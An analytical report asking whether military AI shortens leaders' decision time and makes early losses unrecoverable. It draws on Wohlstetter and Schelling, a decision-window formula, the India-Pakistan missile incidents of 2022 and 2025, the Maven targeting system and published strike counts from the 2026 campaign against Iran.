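# Does military AI shorten decision time and remove the chance to recover from early losses?

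## The two claims and the ideas behind them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed a trained person, such as identifying a vehicle in a satellite image, ranking targets or drafting a plan of attack. Its use has become routine. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that one platform, the Maven Smart System, has replaced between six and ten older systems the US military used to analyze data.

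Analysts who study the risk of war have two worries about military AI. The time claim is that AI shortens leaders' decision window. This window is the time they have left to choose a response after their forces have detected and assessed a threat, and before it is too late to carry that response out. The recovery claim is that AI makes early losses harder to reverse. Recovery is a struck state's ability to restore command, keep or rebuild usable forces, and still affect the outcome of the war.

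People often treat the two claims as one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes countries that fear losing a conventional war so fast that their leaders would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, even to avoid a decapitation strike (an attack meant to kill leaders or cut them off from their forces). These leaders expect both to have very little time and to be unable to recover whatever they lose in it.

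Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose AI lets an attacker prepare in an hour an operation that used to take days, so that the defender's leaders get only minutes of notice. If the defender keeps nuclear missiles on submarines that nobody can find, its leaders can do nothing in those minutes and still retaliate the next day. Suppose instead that analysts spend a year using AI to search satellite images, until they know where all of a rival's mobile missile launchers are hidden. The next crisis may build over weeks, with time for cabinet meetings and mediators, but a single strike could still leave the rival unable to retaliate.

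Military AI could even lengthen decision time. Horowitz points out that software that recognizes a missile launch sooner could give the person who has to respond more time. According to the introduction to a 2026 essay collection, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, new technologies shorten timelines and increase the flow of data in a crisis, but surveillance from space can also give leaders more time to understand what is happening.

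Keeping the two claims apart matters because the problems they describe need different policies. A rule that a human must approve every launch does not help a state whose launchers are all on the enemy's target list. Hiding the launchers better would help that state, even if its leaders got no more time to decide.

### What AI does in sensing, targeting and command

Sensing means finding things and keeping track of them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which software combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual movement. An analyst then sees one candidate site instead of three separate streams of data.

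Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result the targeting cycle, or kill chain. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described a tool that uses AI agents to offer a commander new targets almost at once. AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

Command is deciding what one's own forces will do. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the DASH 3 experiment, software took under a minute to draw up courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Human staff typically needed about 19 minutes. The Air Force rated 97 percent of the best tool's plans as viable, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

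All of these are AI decision-support systems, which offer assessments, targets or options and leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets with no further human choice once someone has switched it on. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this gap rests on the mistaken presumption that advice leaves human judgment intact. In their example, a target is about to move, so an analyst asks the software for strike options that use only aircraft already in the area. The software returns a plan with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. They still decide, but the software has framed their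 options and the target's movement sets their deadline. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it for errors, is an obvious danger under those conditions.

### Two kinds of warning

How long leaders have to decide depends heavily on the kind of warning they get. Strategic warning consists of signs, days or weeks ahead, that an opponent is preparing to attack. Tactical warning is the detection of an attack already launched, and it can come at any moment until the weapons land. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, traces this division to the Cold War, when US intelligence agencies treated strategic warning as their own job and left tactical warning to military operators. Some later writers put strategic warning at six months to two years and extend tactical warning to days or weeks. The older usage is more helpful for questions about decision time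 because a launch is a definite event that changes a leader's choices.

AI might affect strategic warning and warning after a launch differently. Software that notices fuel trucks gathering at a missile base could add days of strategic warning. Software that classifies a launch faster can add only minutes, because the missile's flight is so short. An attacker who uses AI to prepare faster, or to hide the preparations, takes away strategic warning.

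### Where the stability ideas came from

Most of the vocabulary for judging these effects comes from American nuclear strategists of the late 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the comfortable view that two nuclear-armed rivals automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that Soviet aggression would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the Air Force-funded RAND Corporation, answered that the bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, he estimated that any one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

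On this view, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for it. A force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The time claim mostly concerns making and transmitting the decision. The recovery claim mainly concerns survival, though a surviving force is of little use if it never receives orders from its leaders.

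In "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", a 1959 essay reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling called the nuclear balance stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. He illustrated this with a gunfight in the Old West, where either man can kill the other but whoever shoots first probably survives. Each therefore has a reason to shoot simply because the other has one. If both could count on living long enough to fire back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first. First-strike advantage is how much better off a state is if it strikes first than if its opponent does.

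Schelling also did some arithmetic. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to deter one, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of its missiles. If the state has *N* missiles and the attacker fires *k* shots at each, about *N* × (1/2)^*k* survive. To get below 100, the attacker needs just over 200 shots against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. A larger force is therefore disproportionately harder to disarm. (Numbers are not everything: Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, concluded that the types and posture of the forces affect stability more than their overall numbers do.)

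AI could change this calculation in two ways. If better tracking raised the chance of a kill from 50 to 90 percent, 200 shots at 200 missiles would leave about 20 survivors instead of 100. Schelling also assumed that the attacker cannot see, between salvos, which missiles it has already destroyed. An attacker who could see this would not fire at those missiles again, and would need roughly 600 shots instead of 800 against the force of 400. Neither change depends on how long the defender's leaders have to think.

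Schelling observed that if each side trusted its forces to survive, there would be less need to react quickly to what might be a false alarm. A short decision window is therefore most dangerous to a state that expects to lose its forces if it waits. He also doubted that extra warning would be enough on its own. Extra time helps only if a state can do something useful with it. A warned state can put more bombers in the air, but fuel runs out and pilots tire, and an enemy may wait for them to land.

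Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the idea of stability. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) argues that Schelling introduced it in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper on how each side's fear of the other's fear might multiply a small initial probability of attack, and that Wohlstetter then adopted it. But Schelling said that Wohlstetter's paper had profoundly influenced him, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026). What later strategists meant by "stability" drew on both Wohlstetter's concern with forces that survive an attack and Schelling's concern with mutual fear.

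Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, distinguishes it from first-strike stability, which depends only on technical factors such as the accuracy of missiles and the hardness of their silos. He argues that secure forces are necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, because leaders can still misread a signal, take bad advice or panic.

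Strategic stability is a wider concept. It means that neither rival sees a need to start or escalate a war out of fear that the other will attack, though definitions vary. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990) tied the term to survivable forces and to removing incentives for a nuclear first strike. Acton reports that others use it to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even generally peaceful relations. So two analysts who disagree about whether AI undermines strategic stability may mean different things by the term.

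### Three time scales of recovery

Whether a state can recover from early losses depends on the period considered. In the first hours, recovery means being able to strike back, which requires some surviving weapons, a leader or successor with the authority to use them, and a working link between that person and the weapons. For nuclear weapons, this ability is called second-strike capability.

To keep fighting for weeks, the state must repair runways and radars, move its remaining launchers, replace dead commanders and find enough ammunition. Over months or years it has to rebuild, which takes factories, trained people and usually money or help from outside.

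An army can succeed on one scale and fail on another. It could lose most of its aircraft in a morning and still fire missiles for a month, or it could strike back hard on the first day and then run out of supplies. The recent wars with Iran, in which US forces used AI decision-support systems, should therefore be judged on each scale separately.

The fear of losing one's forces also affects leaders who have months to decide. Acton gives the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. The news seems to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba, a decision he had months to think about and which led to one of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War.

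### What would count as evidence

Good evidence for the time claim would be a crisis or realistic exercise in which AI left leaders less time between an assessed warning and the last moment for action. Faster missiles also shorten this time, so a study has to separate their effect from AI's. Governments adopting riskier launch rules and citing the speed of AI-driven war would also support the claim, although this would show what they fear more than what is true. Cases where AI gave leaders more time, by providing earlier warning or speeding up the assessment, would count against the claim.

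Whether military AI shortens decision time depends on whose time is meant. Software that drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19 saves its own commander 18 minutes. The commander can use that time to think or to attack sooner, and the opposing commander loses time only if the attack comes sooner.

The best evidence for the recovery claim would be a state that could not retaliate, fight on or rebuild after an AI-assisted opening strike, but probably could have after a similar strike without AI. This comparison is hard to make because surprise, weak air defenses and good human spies can also make an opening strike decisive, as they did long before AI. A state that restores its command and keeps launching attacks after being struck is evidence against the claim, at least on the time scale in question. Horowitz thinks the evidence to settle the matter for AI in nuclear systems does not exist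 yet.

The number of strikes per day, which often makes headlines, is not by itself evidence for either claim. It measures the attacker's output, which more aircraft, fuller magazines or looser approval rules can raise without AI. In DASH 2, an earlier round of the Air Force experiments, two vendors' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, but the number of problems facing the commander stayed the same. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the machine-made plans would have worked.

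A high strike rate can strain the officers who check targets. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a serious worry about mistakes, but less time for a targeting officer doesn't mean less time for a president. The leaders on both sides have usually decided whether to go to war by the time anyone is counting strikes per day.

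The count also does not show what the strikes hit. A thousand bombs on empty depots may matter less than ten on the bunkers through which a government commands its missiles. The strike rate is informative about the recovery claim only when compared with how fast the defender can repair, hide or replace what it loses.

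## What a decision window consists of and which parts AI changes

The time a president has after an enemy launch is whatever remains of the weapon's flight once other people have done their work. As a formula:

W = F − (d + a + x)

*W* is the decision window and *F* is the flight time from launch to impact. The military spends *d* minutes detecting the launch and confirming it is real, then *a* minutes assessing the attack and briefing the leader. After the leader decides, the military needs *x* minutes to send the order and carry it out.

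The formula applies to leaders who want to fire before the enemy's weapons land, as they must under a policy of launch on warning. Leaders who have a second-strike capability and are prepared to absorb the attack first can take hours or days to decide.

### Where the minutes go

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the US response to a Russian missile attack. An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust about one minute after launch. By minute 4, warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat. If confidence is medium or high, officers spend about five minutes reaching the president and whichever advisers they can find. By minute 10, the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, has briefed the president on the attack and the possible responses. The president then has until about minute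 17 to choose a response. The Pentagon then checks the president's identity and sends a short launch order, the crews authenticate it, and the land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

On these figures, *d* is 4 minutes, *a* is 6, and *x* is 10 if we count until the last land-based missile has launched. A flight time of 27 minutes therefore leaves the president 7. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates the president's time at less than 10 minutes, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, puts it at 2 or 3 at best.

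Published values for *x* also vary, partly because they have different end points. The Congressional Research Service quotes Blair as saying that the first Minuteman missiles (the US land-based force) would fire two minutes after the order. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed about seven minutes for the missiles to reach high altitude after the president's decision. A planner who only wants to launch the first missiles can therefore give the president several more minutes than one who wants to save the whole force.

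The deadline applies only to the missiles in silos and to the people and communication links that would send the order. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads are already exploding on US soil, and bombers attack many hours later. If the president trusts the submarines and a surviving link to them, the seven minutes matter much less.

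Flight times vary more than any of the other terms. The Congressional Research Service gives about 30 minutes for long-range missiles fired from Russian territory at the United States, and perhaps half that for missiles fired from submarines closer to shore. Missiles between neighbors arrive much sooner. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a ballistic missile could fly between India and Pakistan in as little as five minutes. The BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, takes two to five minutes to reach Pakistan from northern or central India, according to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*. Pakistan's cruise missiles are subsonic and take 10 to 15 minutes in the other direction.

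Those figures assume that someone detects the missile in flight. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. In that case *d* equals the flight time and there is no decision window.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a missile flies for 30 minutes, detection and confirmation (*d*) take 5, assessment and briefing (*a*) take 5, and the order takes 8. The leaders have 30 − (5 + 5 + 8) = 12 minutes to decide. If AI halves both *d* and *a*, they have 30 − (2.5 + 2.5 + 8) = 17 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for shorter flights.

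| Flight time (minutes) | Window without AI | Window if AI halves *d* and *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 17 |
| 15 | −3 | 2 |
| 12 | −6 | −1 |
| 5 | −13 | −8 |

If the window is negative, leaders can't wait for an assessed warning, decide, and still launch their weapons before impact. They have to either decide in advance what their forces will do or accept that the enemy's weapons will land first.

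AI adds the same five minutes in every row, but those minutes are worth much more in some rows than in others. With a 30-minute flight, they extend a discussion that would have happened anyway. With a 15-minute flight, they create a window where there was none. With a 12-minute flight they are not quite enough, and with a 5-minute flight even instant detection and briefing would leave the leaders three minutes short, because the order alone takes eight. (A country with such close enemies would presumably try to design a faster launch procedure, which has dangers of its own.)

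### The steps that software could speed up

AI doesn't shorten a missile's flight time, which depends on the missile's speed, its path and the distance to the target. If new missiles arrive sooner than old ones, the cause is a faster engine or a closer launch site. After a launch, AI therefore directly affects the window only through *d*, *a* and *x*, and if it makes those steps faster, the window gets longer.

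Halving *d* and *a* is probably optimistic, because a good part of both has little to do with computing. A satellite can't detect a missile's exhaust before the engine lights. Ground radars can't detect the missile until it climbs into view, which in Blair's timeline happens 10 to 15 minutes after launch, when the president is already deliberating. Faster software could get the president on the phone sooner, but it couldn't make the radar confirmation arrive earlier, so for some of the extra minutes the president would have only the satellite evidence.

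Detection is also quick already. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military (excerpted in Erickson 2025), Chinese satellites reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three or four minutes. Blair's figure for the American system is almost the same, so even perfect software could save only those few minutes.

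AI looks more likely to save time in the assessment step, where people spend part of the time comparing sensor data and preparing options. But they also spend time finding the president and setting up a conference call, and Blair noted that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Good secure phones might therefore help as much as AI. As for *x*, the order is already very short, and much of the remaining time goes to authentication, which few people would want to hurry because it exists to stop an unauthorized launch.

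### Less notice before a launch

AI could do more harm to strategic warning, the notice a defender gets before any launch. An attacker who plans faster shows fewer signs of preparation, and for less time.

Suppose an attacker needs six days to plan an operation and four more to move its forces into place. The defender has a spy in the attacker's headquarters whose report arrives on the third day, which gives the defender seven days of notice. If AI cuts the planning to one day, the whole preparation takes five days, and a report that still arrives on the third day gives only two days of notice. But a defender who has no spy and relies on satellite photographs of the moving forces loses no notice, because the move still takes four days.

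American commanders already describe the first kind of change. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), General Randall Reed, who heads the command that moves US troops and equipment, said AI helps his staff give Strategic Command options earlier, so that it can develop its own plans earlier. Reed's staff also use AI to forecast weather and sea conditions, so they know when they can move forces through an area faster and when they will have to change the route. That could also shorten the visible part of preparation a little.

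These are commanders' statements about their own tools, and neither Reed nor Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, gave a figure in days. If AI eliminated the whole 72-hour cycle in which the US Air Force has traditionally planned a day's air strikes, a defender would lose at most three days of notice from faster planning. Ships and tanker aircraft would still have to cross the ocean. The loss is greatest when the attacker's forces are already in range, since most of the remaining work is then planning.

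A few days' notice is nevertheless worth far more than any time AI can save after a launch. In two days a government can call its opponent, disperse its forces and ask other countries to mediate. In the worked example, AI gave leaders five extra minutes after a launch. If AI also let the attacker hide or rush its preparations, leaders could have less time overall despite those extra minutes.

### Does faster warning give leaders time to think?

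The argument that ending the briefing sooner gives the president more time to decide is correct as far as it goes. If the flight lasts 27 minutes and the briefing ends at minute 6 instead of minute 10, the president has four more minutes. Horowitz adds that people under severe time pressure fall back on quick, intuitive judgments, and that a few more minutes might let them reason more carefully before they respond to what could be a false warning.

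Ruling out false alarms may be the most valuable use of AI here. American officials once needed eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false, according to Scientific American, which also reports that a flock of geese can fool a radar and reflected sunlight can fool an infrared satellite. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways software might help. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect when a sensor's readings resemble those of a broken sensor.

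The gain is still mostly a possibility. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, although he thought its use in neighboring systems was almost certain (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Developers also lack a large set of real nuclear attacks to train a program on, so they have to use simulated ones, as Horowitz points out.

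Any warning crew can also report sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but its reports may then be less accurate. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) found that American doctrine for regional missile warning deliberately accepts possible false warnings to gain time to alert people. This tradeoff makes sense for troops who only have to run to a shelter, but not for a president with the option to launch. The claim that AI gives decision-makers more time therefore depends on the software being faster at the same level of accuracy.

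Real attacks are much rarer than false alarms, so even a large gain in accuracy could still leave most alarms false. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces one false alarm a year and that a real attack happens once in a thousand years. About one alarm in a thousand is then real. If AI removes nine out of ten false alarms and misses no attacks, about one alarm in a hundred is real. A leader should therefore still assume that an alarm is probably false unless other evidence supports it, such as a second kind of sensor or a severe political crisis.

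Experts on warning systems want two physically different sensors, typically a satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack independently. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors, along with optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, and warns that both could undermine this independent confirmation. If a program combines the two sensors' data into one assessment, leaders would get it sooner but have less reason to trust it, because an error in the program can affect the data from both.

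A different objection applies even if the software makes no mistakes. Dennis Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, separates warning from interpretation. AI can detect and classify unusual activity in seconds, but working out what the activity means is much slower because leaders have to judge the other side's intentions, consult allies and consider how their own moves will look. Phua's example is Joint Sword-2024A, a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan could see the ships and aircraft, but they were consistent with a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for a war.

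Leaders who receive a warning often feel they should do something, and they need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. So they raise readiness or send out more surveillance aircraft. The other side sees the precaution and has to interpret it. It may read extra surveillance as a search for targets, or a consultation between allies as the start of a coalition. By the time the first government has understood the original event, it is also dealing with the other side's reaction to its precaution.

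Phua suggests that before leaders act on an AI-enabled warning, they ask whether others can see the response, whether they can reverse it if the assessment changes, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. A government that answered these questions honestly could use an early warning to alert its staff and check its data without moving its bombers.

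Phua's argument is about how governments behave, and he offers no case in which AI caused this kind of spiral. He cites the 1983 Soviet false alarm and a 1995 incident in which Russian leaders had to work out whether a Norwegian rocket was an attack, but acknowledges that neither proves anything about AI. The argument also seems stronger for strategic warning than for the half hour after a launch. If the attack is real, the enemy has already fired, and a visible precaution can hardly provoke it further. During several days of ambiguous troop movements, two governments have plenty of time to alarm each other. The argument does establish that *W* measures the time available for thinking, which leaders may use for other things.

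### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a good test of these distinctions, because the two countries are neighbors with nuclear weapons and very fast missiles. On April 22, terrorists killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on May 7. The political scientist Christopher Clary, in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), writes that Pakistan had ample warning during the 15 days in between. Most observers expected an attack, and the Pakistani authorities tried to reduce the number of people in buildings that India might hit. Strategic warning was therefore long. (It was warning that India would strike, of course, and not of where or at what hour.)

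Tactical warning was very short. Early on May 10, Indian missiles and drones hit several Pakistani air bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which BusinessWorld reported is just over a mile from the military-run body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. In July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile flying toward Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025).

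Sanaullah is a politician and had an interest in making India look reckless. No published military log confirms his figure, so *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* treats it as a reported perception. The figure is at least possible. If a BrahMos flies for two to five minutes and radar operators need 60 to 90 seconds to detect and identify it, between half a minute and four minutes remain, and Sanaullah's figure is at the bottom of that range.

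A more exact comparison comes from March 2022, when India fired a missile, very probably a BrahMos, into Pakistan by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructed its flight from official statements. Pakistan tracked the missile for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 46 seconds over its own territory. So the same kind of missile can leave much more time than Sanaullah described, depending on its route and on where radar first detects it. Even then, Pakistan seems to have detected it late, because the likely launch site was nearly 175 kilometers from the point where tracking began, or roughly three minutes of flight at the missile's reported speed.

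The flight was short because of the missile's speed, not because of AI. A BrahMos travels at about 2.8 times the speed of sound and Pakistan's own cruise missiles at about 0.8, so the slower missile needs three and a half times as long to cover the same distance. A five-minute flight would become one of more than 17 minutes, long enough for a hotline call. AI software that halved the time for detection and identification would have given Pakistan another 30 to 45 seconds. That would have doubled Sanaullah's figure, but a slower missile would have added far more time. Software also can't provide warning before a radar picks up a signal. Pakistan would need more or better-placed radars for that.

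The position is no better for ballistic missiles. Mian and colleagues concluded that either radars or satellites would give India and Pakistan, at best, just enough warning to confirm that an attack was genuine, with no time for leaders to consult. Any response before impact would have to be automatic. Their study dates from 2003, long before current AI, and its result follows from the short distance between the two countries.

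In 2025, Pakistan's officers most needed to know what kind of warhead an incoming missile carried, but their sensors, including radar, could not show this. A program that quickly identified the missile as a BrahMos would have helped somewhat, since the Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear weapon. But Indian media often call it nuclear-capable, and an officer who believed those reports would not have been reassured.

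Pakistan attacked Indian air bases with conventional weapons later the same day, rather than trying to choose a nuclear response within 45 seconds. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the strike on Nur Khan, so close to the capital, "left us with no option but to retaliate". A few missiles at an air base could not destroy Pakistan's ability to strike back, so it could wait for them to land.

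The 2022 accident is closer to what Phua fears. Before it had any explanation from India, Pakistan suspended military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. According to Pakistani officials, India never used the military hotline, and it took two days to issue a public statement. Pakistan took these visible precautions without any need for AI, and because nobody understood the event, a phone call would have helped more than faster radar.

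Accounts differ on what AI did on the Indian side in 2025. Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, argues in Asia Times that it shortened the time between detecting a target and acting on it, which left less room for political judgment. She refers to a system that combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 20 years of intelligence, and that Indian officials credited with about 94 percent accuracy. Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026), in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, think the Indian leadership's decisions may have lagged because the networks were poorly connected and people had to combine data by hand. In their account, India resolved after the war to build AI-enabled data fusion.

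Both could be partly right, since a system that holds old intelligence can help choose a fixed target, such as an air base, even if live data arrives late. But Afzal gives no before-and-after times, and India took 15 days to make the political decision to strike. Any time the software saved was on India's side, somewhere between picking a target and firing at it. Once a BrahMos missile was in the air, Pakistan's time to respond depended on the missile's speed and route and on Pakistan's radars.

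## How much faster AI has made targeting

The American Maven Smart System is the best-documented attempt to shorten the time between picking a target and hitting it. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to search drone video with AI. The software company Palantir now builds the system. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

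### From raw data to a damage report

When an American headquarters wants to destroy a mobile radar, its staff first have to collect data, and Maven probably saves the most time at this step. In 2024, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources. Analysts used to go from one disconnected terminal to another, sometimes with printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, said in an interview that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is right, software that did all the gathering would let one analyst do the work of 33, even if the software were no better than a person at recognizing a radar.

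In the next step, detection, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a radar, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Without the software, nobody would look at most of the images. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. The software is faster than human analysts but was less accurate, at least in 2024. According to Pentagon data from that time, recounted by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, while human analysts identified 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The current version is presumably more accurate.

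The staff then decide whether the radar is a lawful target and how urgent it is. In late 2024 Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior enemy commanders, ranked by strategic importance.

Maven matches a weapon to the radar by listing nearby aircraft and other units and comparing them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move each detection from one system to the next by hand.

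A person has to approve the strike, and Maven can then send the order directly to an artillery unit's software. Maven can put all the evidence on one screen, which saves the officer time finding it, but the officer can approve a strike faster still only by spending less time considering it.

AI does little to speed up the strike itself, because the aircraft still has to fly to the radar. Afterwards, the software can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, but someone still has to collect the pictures of the damage.

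### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Maven owes much of its reputation to one comparison, between 2022 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the invasion. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers looked for possible targets, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units. In the most advanced exercises, those units fired live rounds at practice targets.

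Probasco compared the corps with the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people to match the performance of that cell, which had more than 2,000 staff.

Fewer people achieved the same performance, but the comparison didn't measure how long the work took. Targeting may have taken just as long as before.

The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and Probasco gives no definition of "performance" that an outsider could check. The date is uncertain too, because CSIS places the result in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The saving in staff could still be real. An army that kept all 2,000 people could in principle run a hundred such cells at once and produce targets much faster, though it might not be able to hit them faster.

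Measured times are much harder to find. The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment timed only one step of the cycle, drafting plans. For Maven, the closest thing to a measured rate is one senior targeting officer's estimate, quoted in Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, or about 2.7 times as fast.

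Other officials give far larger numbers. According to CSIS, an official at the agency that ran part of Maven said image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds. Probasco's figure of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour is what Army leaders hope to reach. These are all estimates or aims, and a timed trial of the same task with and without Maven would be better evidence than any of them.

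### The pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran

Maven's largest test so far began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. The published counts of what they hit are confusing because they mix different units and air forces.

The Institute for the Study of War (2026), citing an unnamed American official, reported that the combined US-Israeli force made nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. The War Zone, a military news site, attributed almost the same number to the US military alone. Israel separately said it had struck 500 targets. If 900 was the combined total and the Israeli figure covers the same hours, US forces made about 400 strikes in that time. A combined total seems more plausible, because US forces reported just over 1,000 targets for the whole first day. If they had made 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, they would have nearly stopped for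 the rest of the day.

American totals are clearer after that. Defense One (2026) reported the total for the first day. Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026) gives the total for three days, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* gives the total for ten. Later totals come from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The last column of the table shows the number of new targets in each period divided by the length of that period.

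| End of period | US targets hit so far | New targets per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | Defense One |
| 72 hours | over 1,700 | 350 | Phillips |
| Day 10 | over 5,000 | 470 | Mobility Engineering Technology |
| Day 13 | about 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| Day 29 | over 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| Day 38 | over 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

The average over 38 days is about 340 targets a day, but the first day was three times as intense as that and the last nine days well below it. (The totals are round numbers, so the daily rates are approximate.)

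A target is an item on a list, such as a radar or a headquarters. A strike is an attack, which may hit several targets or use several bombs on one. In this war, the numbers of strikes and targets seem to have been close to equal. Israel reported 10,800 airstrikes on 4,000 "strategic targets" and 6,700 military sites, using more than 18,000 munitions, according to TRT World's *Israel says it carried out 10,800 air strikes on Iran during war* (2026). That is about one strike and 1.7 munitions per target, if the two categories don't overlap. The Americans used roughly one munition per target in the first four days. Adding the two countries' totals gives almost 24,000 targets, but some sites may be on both lists.

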